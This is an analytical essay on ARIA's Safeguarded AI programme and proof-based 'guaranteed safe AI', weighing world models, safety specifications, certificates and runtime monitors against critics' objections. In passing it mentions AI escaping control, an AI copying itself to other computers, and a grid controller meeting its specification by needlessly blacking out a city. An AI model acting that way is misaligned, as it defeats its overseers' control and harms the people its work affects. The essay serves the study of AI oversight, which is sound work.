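# Is ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme a sound bet? Objections to proof-based AI safety guarantees, and the replies

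## What did ARIA bet on, and how has the bet changed?

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative science and technology. The programme started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its founding idea was that society could use very powerful AI if the AI's outputs took effect only after a checking system had received mathematical evidence of their safety. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes online as "davidad", designed the programme and led it for almost three years. ARIA changed the programme's course in November 2025, and Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann, published a new plan in May 2026. The new plan keeps the mathematics but mostly abandons the hope that companies and governments would agree to put powerful AI behind such checks.

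The programme belongs to a family of proposals known as *guaranteed safe AI*. They all combine a mathematical model of the world, a formal statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier, which checks that an AI system meets the statement within the model. The result is a numerical guarantee, for example that the chance of a blackout this year is below one in ten thousand.

### ARIA's remit

Parliament legislated for ARIA in 2022. Amin and Wichers, in *Dominic Cummings' "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, trace the idea to Cummings, Boris Johnson's former adviser, who wanted a British version of DARPA, the American defence research agency. They also quote Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, as saying that ARIA is meant by law to benefit the UK through economic growth, scientific innovation or quality of life. She complained that grants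 to American firms fit poorly with this aim, and ARIA replied that over 80 per cent of its funding goes to UK-based teams. The law also lets ARIA give particular weight to research with a high risk of failure.

The reasoning resembles a venture investor's. If one programme in ten opens up a new technology, that one may repay the cost of the other nine. ARIA asks whether a programme would change people's sense of what is possible or valuable, whether it could bring massive social and economic returns, and whether anyone else is likely to do it. It does not ask how likely the programme is to succeed. As evidence that the field was neglected, Dalrymple reported in *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI* (2023) that fewer than 0.4 per cent of papers at top AI conferences mention keywords related to mathematical proof.

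So "it will probably fail" is a weak objection to a funder of this kind. A critic has to show that the chance of success is close to nil, that success would change little, or that the same money would do more good elsewhere. A change of plan halfway through also doesn't show that the first plan was bad. ARIA appoints programme directors for three years, with a possible two more, and its *Term-limited by design* (2026) says the short terms are meant to make them cut projects that aren't working.

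### An AI that balances an electricity grid

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, named grid balancing as a possible early demonstration, and the example helps explain the vocabulary. Generators must match customers' demand second by second. In Britain, any mismatch changes the frequency of the alternating current, which sits near 50 hertz, falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. If the frequency strays too far, equipment disconnects itself and people lose power. Suppose a neural network decides which power stations and batteries to turn up or down, and does so more cheaply than existing methods. Nobody can tell from its weights what it will do when the grid is under stress.

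One could test it on ten thousand simulated days. A blackout would reveal a fault, but ten thousand days without one wouldn't show what happens in conditions that nobody simulated. Dalrymple makes the same complaint about the two standard ways of checking language models: evaluations, which sample a model's answers to a finite set of questions, and red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke bad behaviour. He wanted a probabilistic guarantee that holds for every starting condition in an infinite set of plausible ones.

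To get one, somebody first has to write a *world model*, an explicit mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. For the grid, the model has a state x(t), which lists the output of each generator, the charge in each battery, the load on each line and the frequency at time t. It also has rules for how the state changes when the network issues an instruction. Some uncertainties, such as errors in tomorrow's wind forecast, have usable probabilities. For others, such as where a saboteur would strike, the model allows every possibility within a range. Dalrymple wanted a modelling language that could express both kinds of uncertainty.

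The model can be a *sound overapproximation* rather than an exact description, meaning that it includes all the behaviour that occurs in the real grid but may also allow some that never would. For example, a model in which demand can jump by up to two gigawatts in a minute is sound on that point if real demand never jumps by more. Teams of people have to audit the model, because all the later steps depend on it.

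A *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, or how improbable they must be. In the original thesis the typical specification has a precondition and a bound: if A is true of the system at time t₀, then the probability of B at time t₁ lies within a certain range. For the grid it might read:

if no more than two large generators are out of service at t₀, then P(frequency leaves 49.5–50.5 hertz before t₁) ≤ 0.0001.

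Dalrymple also wanted specifications that compare the AI's actions with inaction, such as a limit on the probability that it harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

Next comes the *proof certificate*, a mathematical object that shows the specification is met and is much easier to check than to find. One kind on Dalrymple's list, the barrier certificate, is simple enough to write out. It is a function V that assigns a number to every state of the grid, with these properties:

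- V(x) ≥ 0 in every state x;
- V(x) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state;
- from any state that is still safe, the expected value of V one step later is no higher than V now, whatever the model allows to happen.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is therefore at most V(x₀), the value at the start. The same bound applies to a gambler who enters a casino with V(x₀) pounds, cannot go into debt, and plays only games that are fair or worse. His chance of leaving with a pound or more is at most V(x₀), because if it were higher he would make a profit on average. If V(x₀) is 0.0001, the grid controller meets the specification above.

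Finding such a function for a national grid may take an enormous search. Checking one means checking the conditions for a single time step, though still for all states at once, which is a heavy job for a large system but a good deal lighter than following every possible future. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, her revised thesis of May 2026, relies on this division of labour: AI does the searching, while the program that checks, the *verifier*, stays small enough for people to trust. Nobody has to trust the AI that proposed the certificate, since a sound verifier rejects a wrong one. (Dalrymple was not sure that such proofs would be feasible everywhere. He therefore also admitted weaker evidence, such as the record of a randomised calculation that provably approaches the right answer if it runs for long enough.)

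A *gatekeeper* lets the network control the grid only if the network comes with acceptable evidence of safety. Once the network is running, a *runtime monitor* compares incoming measurements with the model. If a storm damages the grid in a way the model had excluded, a simpler and more cautious *backup controller* takes over. In the original design, AI would do much of the work at every stage. It would draft models and specifications with human experts, search for proofs, and train a type of controller that is easy to verify.

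Two limits are part of the design. A certificate proves facts about the model, and these apply to the real grid only as far as the model is sound. Dalrymple also limited the proposal to certifying solutions to particular problems. In 2023 he wrote that proving a general-purpose AI safe in all its uses "may be impossible", but that people could use general AI to produce these solutions.

### The premises of the original bet

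Dalrymple's ambition went well beyond grids. By the end of the programme, he hoped to demonstrate an AI system that beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. He wanted the demonstration to convince scientists that a path of development was feasible in which people used frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. One eventual use of those systems would be to defend humanity against AI that had escaped control. He thought rival developers could rationally agree to follow this path if it took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI along the way.

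He backed this with a small game-theoretic model in which two players each choose between AI with guarantees and mainstream AI. If the route with guarantees is slow and earns little, each player does better with mainstream AI whatever the other does, even where both would prefer mutual restraint. If the route is quick and profitable enough, an agreement can hold because each player does best to show restraint as long as the other does, although a player who expects the other to break the agreement will still break it first. Even five per cent might be enough compensation, because the sacrifice is temporary. In Dalrymple's worked case, the restricted period lasts ten years and yields 16.9 per cent of mainstream returns; with future income discounted at 5.33 per cent a year, the players keep about 66 per cent of the total value. All these inputs are assumptions, and he labelled the theory of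 change "aspirational".

He organised the programme around three sceptical claims that he wanted to refute: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that training AI to meet such a specification would never be economically competitive, and that nobody would use the result. In more detail, five things must be true for the research to make the world safer.

1. People, with help from AI, can build models faithful enough for a guarantee about the model to hold in the world.
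2. They can write down what safety means in a formal specification.
3. AI can find the proofs, and a trusted program can check them, for systems large enough to matter.
4. All of this can happen before dangerous AI is widespread.
5. Demonstrations will persuade companies and states to require gatekeepers.

The following sections examine these premises. The full argument needs all five to hold, and if each independently had a 70 per cent chance, that would happen about one time in six. But Dalrymple thought the programme would be valuable if any one of its three demonstrations succeeded. A better language for modelling power grids, for example, would be worth having even if nobody adopted gatekeepers.

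### How ARIA divided the money

Under the original thesis, the programme had a tooling strand, a machine-learning strand and an applications strand. The tooling strand was to produce the modelling language, the proof checker and the interfaces, and to research how the people affected should choose acceptable levels of risk. ARIA's list of funded work, *Safeguarded AI*, names 22 theory projects, many in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how structures fit together. *ARIA*, an early 2025 funding notice from Innovate UK Business Connect, lists £14.2m for the software and interfaces.

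ARIA reserved £18m, close to a third of the budget, for a single non-profit organisation to do the machine learning. The organisation would work under tight security, because a method for building AI that reliably meets any specification would also work for people with malicious specifications. The applications strand began with small grants to teams that would study particular industries and draft models by hand, with a few full-sized projects to follow.

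ARIA then cancelled the machine-learning strand before choosing the organisation, because Dalrymple had come to expect that ordinary commercial progress would supply most of the capabilities it was meant to develop. The £18m went to tooling. ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical industries and turned the strand towards cybersecurity. (It renumbered the strands as well, so that "Technical Area 2" means machine learning in the original thesis and applications in the revised one.)

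### Chronology

- 2022: Dalrymple published his Open Agency Architecture, an outline of how people could use AI to build a world model, agree on specifications and train systems that provably meet them.
- 23 November 2023: ARIA published the paper by Dalrymple on mathematics and modelling, which marked out the field from which the programme came.
- February 2024: the first version of the original thesis appeared. Dalrymple later revised it in response to public comment.
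- May 2024: Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others published the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which gave the wider family its name.
- August 2024: Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, joined the programme as scientific director.
- April 2025: nine teams across the UK were at work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).
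- 28 November 2025: in an interview with the agency, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained the change of course.
- Spring 2026: Ammann, who had worked on the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director. ARIA announced the handover as recent on 30 April, and Dalrymple stayed on as technical advisor.
- May 2026: ARIA published the revised thesis and, on 20 May, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals in cybersecurity. It had one track for teams that build and verify software and another for a team that attacks the results.
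- August 2026: ARIA rearranged its research fields and moved the programme from "Mathematics for Safe AI" to its present heading, *Trust Everything, Everywhere*.
- By late November 2026: ARIA had committed £22m to eight cybersecurity projects, or £2.75m each on average. The targets listed in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further round of applications had closed on 31 October, with answers due on 30 November, according to a second notice from Innovate UK Business Connect.

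### The revised bet

Ammann starts from a different problem, which is that AI agents now write software far faster than anyone can check it. She expects the same gap to open in engineering and science. The programme's answer is an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified work, tried first on security-critical software. She hopes for benefits from the verified systems themselves, from what others build with the toolkit after 2027, and from the example that working systems set for engineers and regulators. She still lists power grids among the later applications.

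The revised bet still needs models, specifications and proofs, but these are easier to produce in cybersecurity. A program is already a formal object, so a model of it starts much closer to the real thing than a model of a grid does, although somebody still has to specify what the hardware does and what an attacker can do. The deadline in the fourth premise has also changed. ARIA no longer counts on finishing before dangerous AI spreads, so the work has to strengthen defences while that happens. Only the hope of setting a good example remains from the fifth premise, because Ammann judges that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The revised thesis is more plausible than the original, but its success would achieve less. Verified firewalls and operating systems would make a hostile AI's work harder, but they would not control how companies deploy their most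 powerful models, which was the point of the original scheme.

With the machine-learning strand gone, the programme also relies on frontier models that other organisations train, a dependence it originally planned to manage in-house. Ammann lists as an open question whether it should assume that those models "remain reasonably steerable through 2030".

Two critics come up repeatedly in the debate. Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and models, and that the physical world is too complicated to model well enough for strong guarantees about AI. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at the AI company Anthropic, doubts that formal proof can do for advanced AI what it has done for small, well-understood pieces of software. Both wrote about guaranteed safe AI in general, which includes some proposals to guarantee the behaviour of highly general systems acting in an open world. An argument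 that defeats those proposals may not apply to a certified grid controller or a verified encryption library.

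## Can a world model be faithful enough to support a guarantee?

A certificate for the grid controller holds for the real grid only if the model includes everything that could cause a blackout. Andrew Dickson thinks nobody will soon build such a model for the AI threats people fear most. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) quotes his objections at length and answers them. She took over the ARIA programme about a year later.

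Dickson argues that a proof derives consequences from rules, and that engineers' rules for the physical world are approximations, so any guarantee will concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He adds that prediction also requires knowing the state from which a system starts, and that for most serious threats nobody can measure that state in enough detail. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, concede part of this in a footnote, noting that a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic to people, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells.

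Dickson also warns against reading too much into past successes. The computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars ran formally verified software. The proof covered bugs in the code, but not the physical process of landing or even a defective transistor in the same computer. He is right that the lander doesn't show that people can verify physical behaviour. The example is weaker evidence that they can't, since nobody had tried to model the descent with the verification tool.

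Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintained Hypothesis, a program that searches at random for inputs that break software, and he says he likes formal verification. But in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he tells advocates of guaranteed safe AI that they have "just moved" the problem "around a bit". Instead of convincing him that an AI is safe, they now have to convince him that the world model matches the world and that the verification is sound. He would rather they did *threat modelling* directly, which means listing the things that could go wrong and arguing, for each, why it would or wouldn't happen.

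These objections also apply to ARIA's programme. Dalrymple's original thesis makes the audited world model the "root of trust" for the whole system. In the revised thesis, Ammann likewise expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proving.

### A model can be right without being exact

Ammann grants that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect. She replies that a model can be inexact and still be true, as in the sound overapproximation of the previous section. Logicians distinguish this *soundness* from *completeness*, which would mean that one could deduce every truth about a system from its model. A safety guarantee needs soundness, but only enough completeness to rule out the accident in question.

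Where modellers are unsure, they widen the model until it covers reality. They can assign probabilities to the possibilities, or give a range of possibilities without probabilities, which is called *nondeterminism*. *Imprecise probability* combines the two by using a set of probability distributions, and the guarantee has to hold for the worst of them.

Suppose, for example, that two generators each have a 1 to 3 per cent chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance of both happening on the same day is at most 0.09 per cent. But a cold snap or a faulty software update could knock out both generators. If the modeller doesn't know how strongly such causes link the failures, the model has to allow for a joint probability of up to 3 per cent, more than thirty times as high. A model that allows this wider range is safer to rely on, but it is much harder to prove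 anything reassuring with it.

Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people in the same way. They doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable, so they would have the model specify a class of possible behaviours and have the verifier check the AI against all of them. A self-driving car's model might allow the driver in front to brake at any moment as hard as the brakes permit, which is workable. But if it also allows any pedestrian to leap into the road at any moment, only a parked car can pass the check. A model that allows every behaviour is sound but supports no useful guarantee, and much of the disagreement between Ammann and her critics is about how often one can avoid models that are too permissive to be useful.

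Ranges also partly address Dickson's point about initial conditions. The bound in Dalrymple's original thesis covers a set of starting conditions, so nobody has to measure the true one completely. The true one must lie in that set, which must be small enough for the proof to succeed.

Modellers can also leave out detail. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned to play entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber, so the engineers replaced the rubber with three extra springs. She says this was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. The example shows that a crude abstraction can be useful when an error only loses a point, but not that it can be sound, because nobody certified how far the springs might depart from the rubber, as she acknowledges.

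For such cases she relies on the runtime monitor and its fallback. A reading outside the range the model allows proves the model wrong, but readings inside it are much weaker evidence that the model is right, since it may be wrong about something that hasn't happened yet. The revised thesis keeps runtime monitoring as an additional layer of defence.

Ammann's last reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that people can at least inspect hers because they are written down. Dalrymple and colleagues go further and argue that if nobody can model the world well enough to show that an AI meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure by any method that it does. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks testing is free of assumptions. But certifying a probability of one in ten thousand is a stronger claim than reporting ten thousand uneventful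 days of testing, so it needs better support.

The same paper argues, more ingeniously, that an AI could endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably. To do so it would need an accurate model of the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is weak because an attacker needs only one plan to succeed and can correct it along the way, while a guarantee has to cover every course of events that the specification mentions. People might also be unable to read, let alone audit, whatever model a dangerous AI had in its weights.

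### What is a proof worth if the model may be wrong?

A little arithmetic makes Hatfield-Dodds's complaint more precise. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most ε if the model is sound, and that the chance of the model being unsound is δ. Harm that occurs with a sound model has a probability of at most ε. Harm that occurs with an unsound model can't be more probable than the unsoundness itself, which is δ. So

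P(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1 per cent, the bound is 1.0001 per cent. If mathematicians improve the proof until ε is one in a billion, the bound is still about 1 per cent, but if modellers halve δ, it falls to about 0.5 per cent.

The proof can't supply δ. In principle somebody could derive the model from the basic laws of physics and prove that the derivation lost nothing, but Dalrymple and colleagues describe the computational complexity of this as immense. The human auditors in Dalrymple's plan would have to judge the model from experiments, the record of similar models and their knowledge of the field. An audit can hardly establish that the chance of a serious omission is below one in ten thousand, which was the bound in the grid example. That guarantee should therefore be stated as one in ten thousand if the model is sound.

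The risk also accumulates over time. In another footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most p in each time step. If an AI provably meets its specification in the model, it will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. If each step lasts an hour and p is one in a million, the chance that the AI fails to meet its specification over a year may be as high as 0.9 per cent.

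Hatfield-Dodds is right, then, that the problem has moved. Whether the move helps depends on whether the world model is easier to check than the AI. For a power grid it probably is. AI companies replace their AI models every few months, while the equations for a transmission line stay the same, so engineers can audit a grid model once and use most of it for many controllers. They can also read it, which nobody can do with a neural network's weights. Threat modelling doesn't compete with this approach, because somebody has to do it anyway to write the world model. A formal model then lets a computer search for combinations of failures that a person would overlook. His advice is better where the hard part is thinking of the threats at all, as with a chatbot that talks to millions of strangers, because formalising an incomplete list adds work and very little safety.

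The bound ε + δ is pessimistic, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident. If a fraction h of model errors causes harm, the total risk is at most ε + δh. A monitor and a fallback that prevent harm in nine cases out of ten reduce h to 0.1 and the total risk to about 0.1 per cent.

There is also a reason to expect h to be high. In the original design, training searches for the controller that performs best within the model. If the model understates how hot a certain power line gets, the best-scoring controller may well overload that line. Optimisation tends to select controllers that rely on the places where the model is too optimistic, so the errors that remain after an audit may do more damage than random errors would.

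### Stable systems and chaotic ones

How much does a small inaccuracy matter? That depends on what the system does with it. Let e(t) be the gap at step t between the real value of some quantity and the model's prediction. Each step multiplies the existing gap by a number a and adds a fresh error w:

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1 and e(0) = 0.

Suppose that the guarantee holds as long as the gap stays within 5.

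If a = 1.1, the worst possible gap after t steps is 1.1ᵗ − 1. This is 4.56 after 18 steps and 5.12 after 19, so the guarantee lasts for 18 steps. If a = 0.9, with the same modelling error in each step, the worst possible gap is 1 − 0.9ᵗ, which never reaches 1.

Better modelling does little for the unstable system. Reducing w tenfold, to 0.01, extends the guarantee with a = 1.1 from 18 steps to only 41. With w back at 0.1, bad starting data that creates an initial gap of 1 shortens the guarantee to 11 steps. With a = 0.9, the same initial gap does no lasting harm, and the total never exceeds 1. So Dickson's argument about initial conditions is strong for systems that amplify small differences and weak for systems that damp them.

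Chaotic systems, such as the weather, amplify small differences, but engineers spend much of their effort building systems that don't. When the frequency of the British grid falls below 50 hertz, generators produce more power, which pushes it back up. In the same notation, but with e as the distance from the target, a controller that removes 0.2·e at each step turns a = 1.1 into a = 0.9. But a generator at full output can't produce more, and after a large enough disturbance one failure can set off the next. The grid specification in the previous section therefore began with the precondition that no more than two large generators are out of service, which limits the guarantee to conditions in which the feedback works.

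An unstable system may still allow a series of short guarantees. With a = 1.1, an operator can measure the real value again before step 18 and start over from the new reading. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running an AI for a fixed period, then stopping it or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This is practical if measurement and proof are quick and the system has a safe mode.

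Ammann draws the boundary in about the same place. She recommends the method for fields that have solid science and aren't dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids, supply chains and research processes. She thinks it works poorly for problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless those actions average out across many people. Unless customers all panic at once, a supermarket can predict what a million of them will buy, even though it can't predict what one will. She also excludes safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety in it.

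Most of the demonstrations Dalrymple proposed to ARIA in 2024 fall on the favourable side of this boundary. Besides grids, he listed supply chains, clinical trials and the allocation of radio channels in mobile networks. Dickson's arguments therefore apply less strongly to these demonstrations than to proposals for guaranteeing the behaviour of general AI. They apply more strongly to Dalrymple's further hope of using such systems to defend humanity against rogue AI, because an intelligent attacker would look for whatever the defender's model leaves out, and the conflict would take place in a highly unstable environment.

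### Bounds without forecasts

Dalrymple returned to the question in 2026, after leaving the director's job, in *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host said he had never understood how anyone could become confident enough in a world model to let an AI act on it. Dalrymple replied that a world model in his sense helps answer questions such as whether one can prove that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1 per cent. He said that people wrongly imagine a simulator, and that no model will predict the weather fifteen years ahead.

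Chaos rules out long-term forecasts but not all long-term guarantees, which qualifies the lesson of the unstable example. Nobody can forecast the swirls in a pan of boiling water, but the energy that the stove supplies limits how violent they can get. Dalrymple mentions energy arguments of this sort, in which a system's total energy caps the probability of a large fluctuation. But these guarantees cover totals and extremes, and safety often depends on particulars. Knowing a bound on the number of hurricanes, for example, is little help in predicting whether one will hit a certain nuclear plant.

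He proposes building large proofs from small ones through *assume-guarantee reasoning*. One engineer proves that a battery delivers steady power as long as the voltage on its line stays within a certain range. Another proves that the line keeps the voltage in that range as long as the equipment on it draws no more than a certain load. If the conditions fit together and the argument isn't circular, the two proofs combine into one about the whole installation, without anyone having to simulate it all in detail.

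Neural networks can help with hard calculations, such as solving the equations of fluid flow. If a network proposes a solution, one can substitute it into the equations and measure how far it is from satisfying them, so nobody has to trust the network. This is a good way to separate trusted science from untrusted computation. But the measured mismatch corresponds to w in the example above. It limits the error introduced at each moment, and the accumulated error stays small only where the system damps it.

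He is optimistic mainly because good scientific theories are short. For centuries, scientists who looked for simple laws have found ones that held up in new situations. Physicists have also tested their laws at scales of energy and length far beyond any that affect a power station, so new physics is unlikely to cause surprises in infrastructure. He contrasts theories with engineering designs such as a graphics chip, whose billions of components nobody can take in as a whole. He expects the best solutions to large problems, and the proofs that they work, to be just as complicated, and the assumptions underneath to be simple enough that the scientific community can just barely understand them.

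The argument is convincing for the physical laws in the model but much less so for the rest of it. A model of a power grid has to include the rating of each transformer, the settings of the protective relays and the ways operators and software misbehave, none of which follows from Maxwell's equations. A guarantee is more likely to fail because a relay has the wrong setting than because Maxwell's equations are wrong. There are no short, comparably reliable theories of markets or attackers to start from.

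Dalrymple acknowledges that the work is large, and imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists using AI to help audit formal versions of existing knowledge. In the interview, he expected Safeguarded AI to have some useful modelling tools by the end of 2027, and said it had so far funded mostly theory. The programme could show that the tools work on a few systems, but someone else would have to build a model on the scale he describes.

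### Can anyone prove a DNA sequence harmless?

The sharpest exchange about world models concerns machines that make DNA to order. In 2023, physicist Max Tegmark and computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that such machines should carry formal proofs of safety. Hatfield-Dodds understood this to mean that a machine would prove each sequence safe for humans, and said this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He pointed out that biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and that the calculation would require quantum chemistry. Dickson argued that predicting how harmful a virus is would require simulating an entire human body.

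Ammann answered Dickson by proposing an overapproximation. To show that a virus can't infect people, it is enough to show that it can't enter a human cell, without predicting the course of the disease. She would model how every protein the virus encodes interacts with every protein on the surface of human cells, in a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect anybody. She accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

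This answers Dickson's objection, because infection requires entry, and a proof that entry is impossible makes the simulated body unnecessary. But the safety test has gaps. Influenza viruses attach to a sugar on the cell surface, which a check of protein against protein could miss. Herpes simplex uses several of its own proteins together to get in, so testing them one pair at a time isn't enough. A modeller could add sugars and combinations of proteins, but this would require more computation and produce more false alarms.

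A larger omission is harm that doesn't involve a virus. In the DNA-screening example given by Dalrymple and colleagues, the specification also covers toxic chemicals and other substances that damage health, and a gene for a toxin can be dangerous without a virus. Hatfield-Dodds's point about chemistry also still applies, because somebody has to put a sound bound on how two proteins interact, including proteins nobody has seen before. Ammann calls the scheme too hard for current capabilities. She also says that a test of binding alone would flag many useful drugs, so she adds a store of antibodies against each suspicious protein and a system to watch for outbreaks. These might be excellent public health measures, but they respond to danger and don't prove that there is none.

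Omohundro replied under Ammann's essay that he and Tegmark had assumed a whitelist of sequences, drawn up for instance by a biosafety board, and a machine that would refuse to make anything not on it. They had never wanted the machine to work out which sequences are safe. That removes the need for the thousand years of microbiology. Checking whether a sequence is on a list is a simple computation, and programmers can verify the software that does it. An AI that had escaped control could not use such a machine to print a new pathogen, provided nobody had tampered with the hardware.

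The whitelist leaves the biology to the board, which has no proof to rely on and must judge by the usual methods. The board also has to consider whether someone could join several permitted fragments into something dangerous. A strict list would stop a good deal of legitimate work, since researchers often want a sequence because nobody has made it before. The rule also offers no protection against misuse of machines that don't follow it.

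Omohundro's clarification doesn't cover every proposal in the wider family, either. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which he co-wrote, gives a DNA-screening example in which an AI agent verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a bound. The world model in that example is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology". This is very close to the proposal that Hatfield-Dodds ridiculed, and his objection succeeds against it, at least for now.

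In 2026 Dalrymple again chose an easier target. He would verify that an automated factory makes only protective masks, so that the world could have a great many of them before an outbreak, instead of trying to verify that a genetic code isn't a virus. Like Omohundro, he makes the proof tractable by choosing a question about a machine rather than the human body. DNA synthesis was not among the demonstrations he listed for ARIA in 2024, so the dispute bears far more on the wider family of proof-based approaches than on the agency's programme.

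### Is a useful overapproximation possible, and why monitor a guarantee?

In a comment under Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations could be feasible without being vacuous. He welcomed runtime monitoring but said it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". He also complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the method is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it matters.

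He goes too far on overapproximations. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work in which engineers wrote adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, in settings that were known or controllable. They also describe guarantees of collision avoidance as routine in robotics. These models cover limited situations, and it is debatable whether each is strictly sound, but they aren't vacuous. Nobody has produced anything comparable for an AI that converses with the public or designs organisms, so his scepticism is the sensible default in those cases. His complaint about domains also applies to the original thesis, in which Dalrymple moved from grids and supply chains to the defence of humanity in a few steps.

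Hatfield-Dodds wrote that he would love to see a demonstration project and perhaps lose his bet. A controller for a real grid, with a published model and a year or two of operation, would have been a good test, because engineers could have counted how often the grid's behaviour fell outside the range the model allowed. ARIA made such a test less likely when it dropped the planned second phase of physical applications. The gap between model and reality is smaller in the revised programme's cybersecurity projects, but it still exists. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. In some memory chips, a program that repeatedly reads one row of cells can flip bits in an adjacent row. A proof that assumes stored data stays intact does not cover that attack.

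His remark about monitoring is logically mistaken. The guarantee assumes that the model is accurate, and the monitor is there in case it isn't. Engineers fit a safety valve to a boiler for the same reason, even when they have calculated the boiler's strength. In the earlier notation, the proof limits ε and the monitor reduces h, the share of model errors that end in harm. A monitor would be pointless only if δ were zero, and Ammann doesn't claim that it is.

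He has a point about the word "guarantee". If δ is 1 per cent and ε is one in a million, nearly all the remaining risk depends on the quality of the model and the monitor, and a company that advertised the one in a million would mislead its customers. The monitor also needs its own evidence. It can detect only what its sensors measure, and it has to act before the damage is done. A grid operator may have seconds or minutes to switch to a cautious controller. But if a laboratory has already released a pathogen, or an AI has copied itself to other computers, a warning that the model was wrong comes too late for any fallback to undo the harm.

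## Can safety be written down as a specification?

Even with a perfect model of the power grid, engineers would still have to tell the verifier what counts as safe. The specification given earlier limits only the chance that the frequency leaves 49.5–50.5 hertz. When demand exceeds supply, cutting off customers is a dependable way to hold the frequency up. A controller could therefore black out Leeds every evening and still meet the specification, with a valid proof.

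*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls this the *intent-specification gap*. People's idea of safety is rich and partly unspoken, and a formula captures only some of it. A system that optimises hard for the formula tends to find outcomes that satisfy it but that people would consider unsafe. Engineers could add a limit on disconnections, then an exception for emergencies, then a definition of an emergency.

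The essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* is an example of such patching. It claimed that if every car follows certain driving rules, the cars will have accidents only when their sensors are wrong. Later edits added the conditions that no pedestrian jumps out where there is no crossing, nobody does anything else illegal, and no meteor or lightning strikes. Another edit changed "have" accidents to "cause" accidents. That makes the claim easier to defend, but passengers may care more about whether they crash than about who caused it.

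The gap adds a term to the bound in the previous section, where ε was the proven limit on the probability of harm and δ the chance that the model is unsound. Let γ be the probability of harm that the specification doesn't count as harm. Then

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ + γ.

Better proofs reduce ε and better models reduce δ, but neither reduces γ. A runtime monitor doesn't help much either, because it compares measurements with the model, and when Leeds loses power as the model predicted, the two agree.

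Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover all future effects that are relevant to the safety specification. This limit is sensible, as nobody could model everything, but it means that a hazard missing from the specification may be missing from the model too. Their definition also allows a set of specifications instead of just one. If three groups of engineers each write down what they mean by a safe grid, and the controller has to satisfy all three, a hazard is missed only if every group forgot it. However, the controller must also obey every group's needless restrictions.

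### Dietterich's objection

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher and emeritus professor at Oregon State University, thinks more careful drafting would not be enough. In a comment quoted in Ammann's essay, he wrote that nobody can prove a system safe in an open world, because the proof would need a perfect measure of *epistemic uncertainty*, which is uncertainty that comes from ignorance rather than chance. He thinks no such measure is possible. Engineers can estimate how often a brake fails by testing brakes, but they can't run tests with a kind of scooter that nobody has invented yet. A car would have to detect that such a scooter was new to it in order to act cautiously around it, and Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee that it will.

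*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a paper on automated driving, also argues that engineers can reduce the uncertainty of an open world but never eliminate it, so they have to keep monitoring vehicles in the field. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that proving an AI safe in the real world is probably impossible even in principle, because people might be wrong about how the world works.

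Ammann doesn't need the kind of proof they rule out, because her guarantees are conditional on a model. Dietterich accepts conditional proofs. He suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" and said researchers could measure progress by how far they shrink the assumptions. His objection is decisive against anyone who promises unconditional safety, but for ARIA it mainly shows where the method will be weak. Engineers have made railways nearly closed worlds with fences, signals and timetables, so they can write a nearly correct list of what may appear on the track, which nobody can do for a city street.

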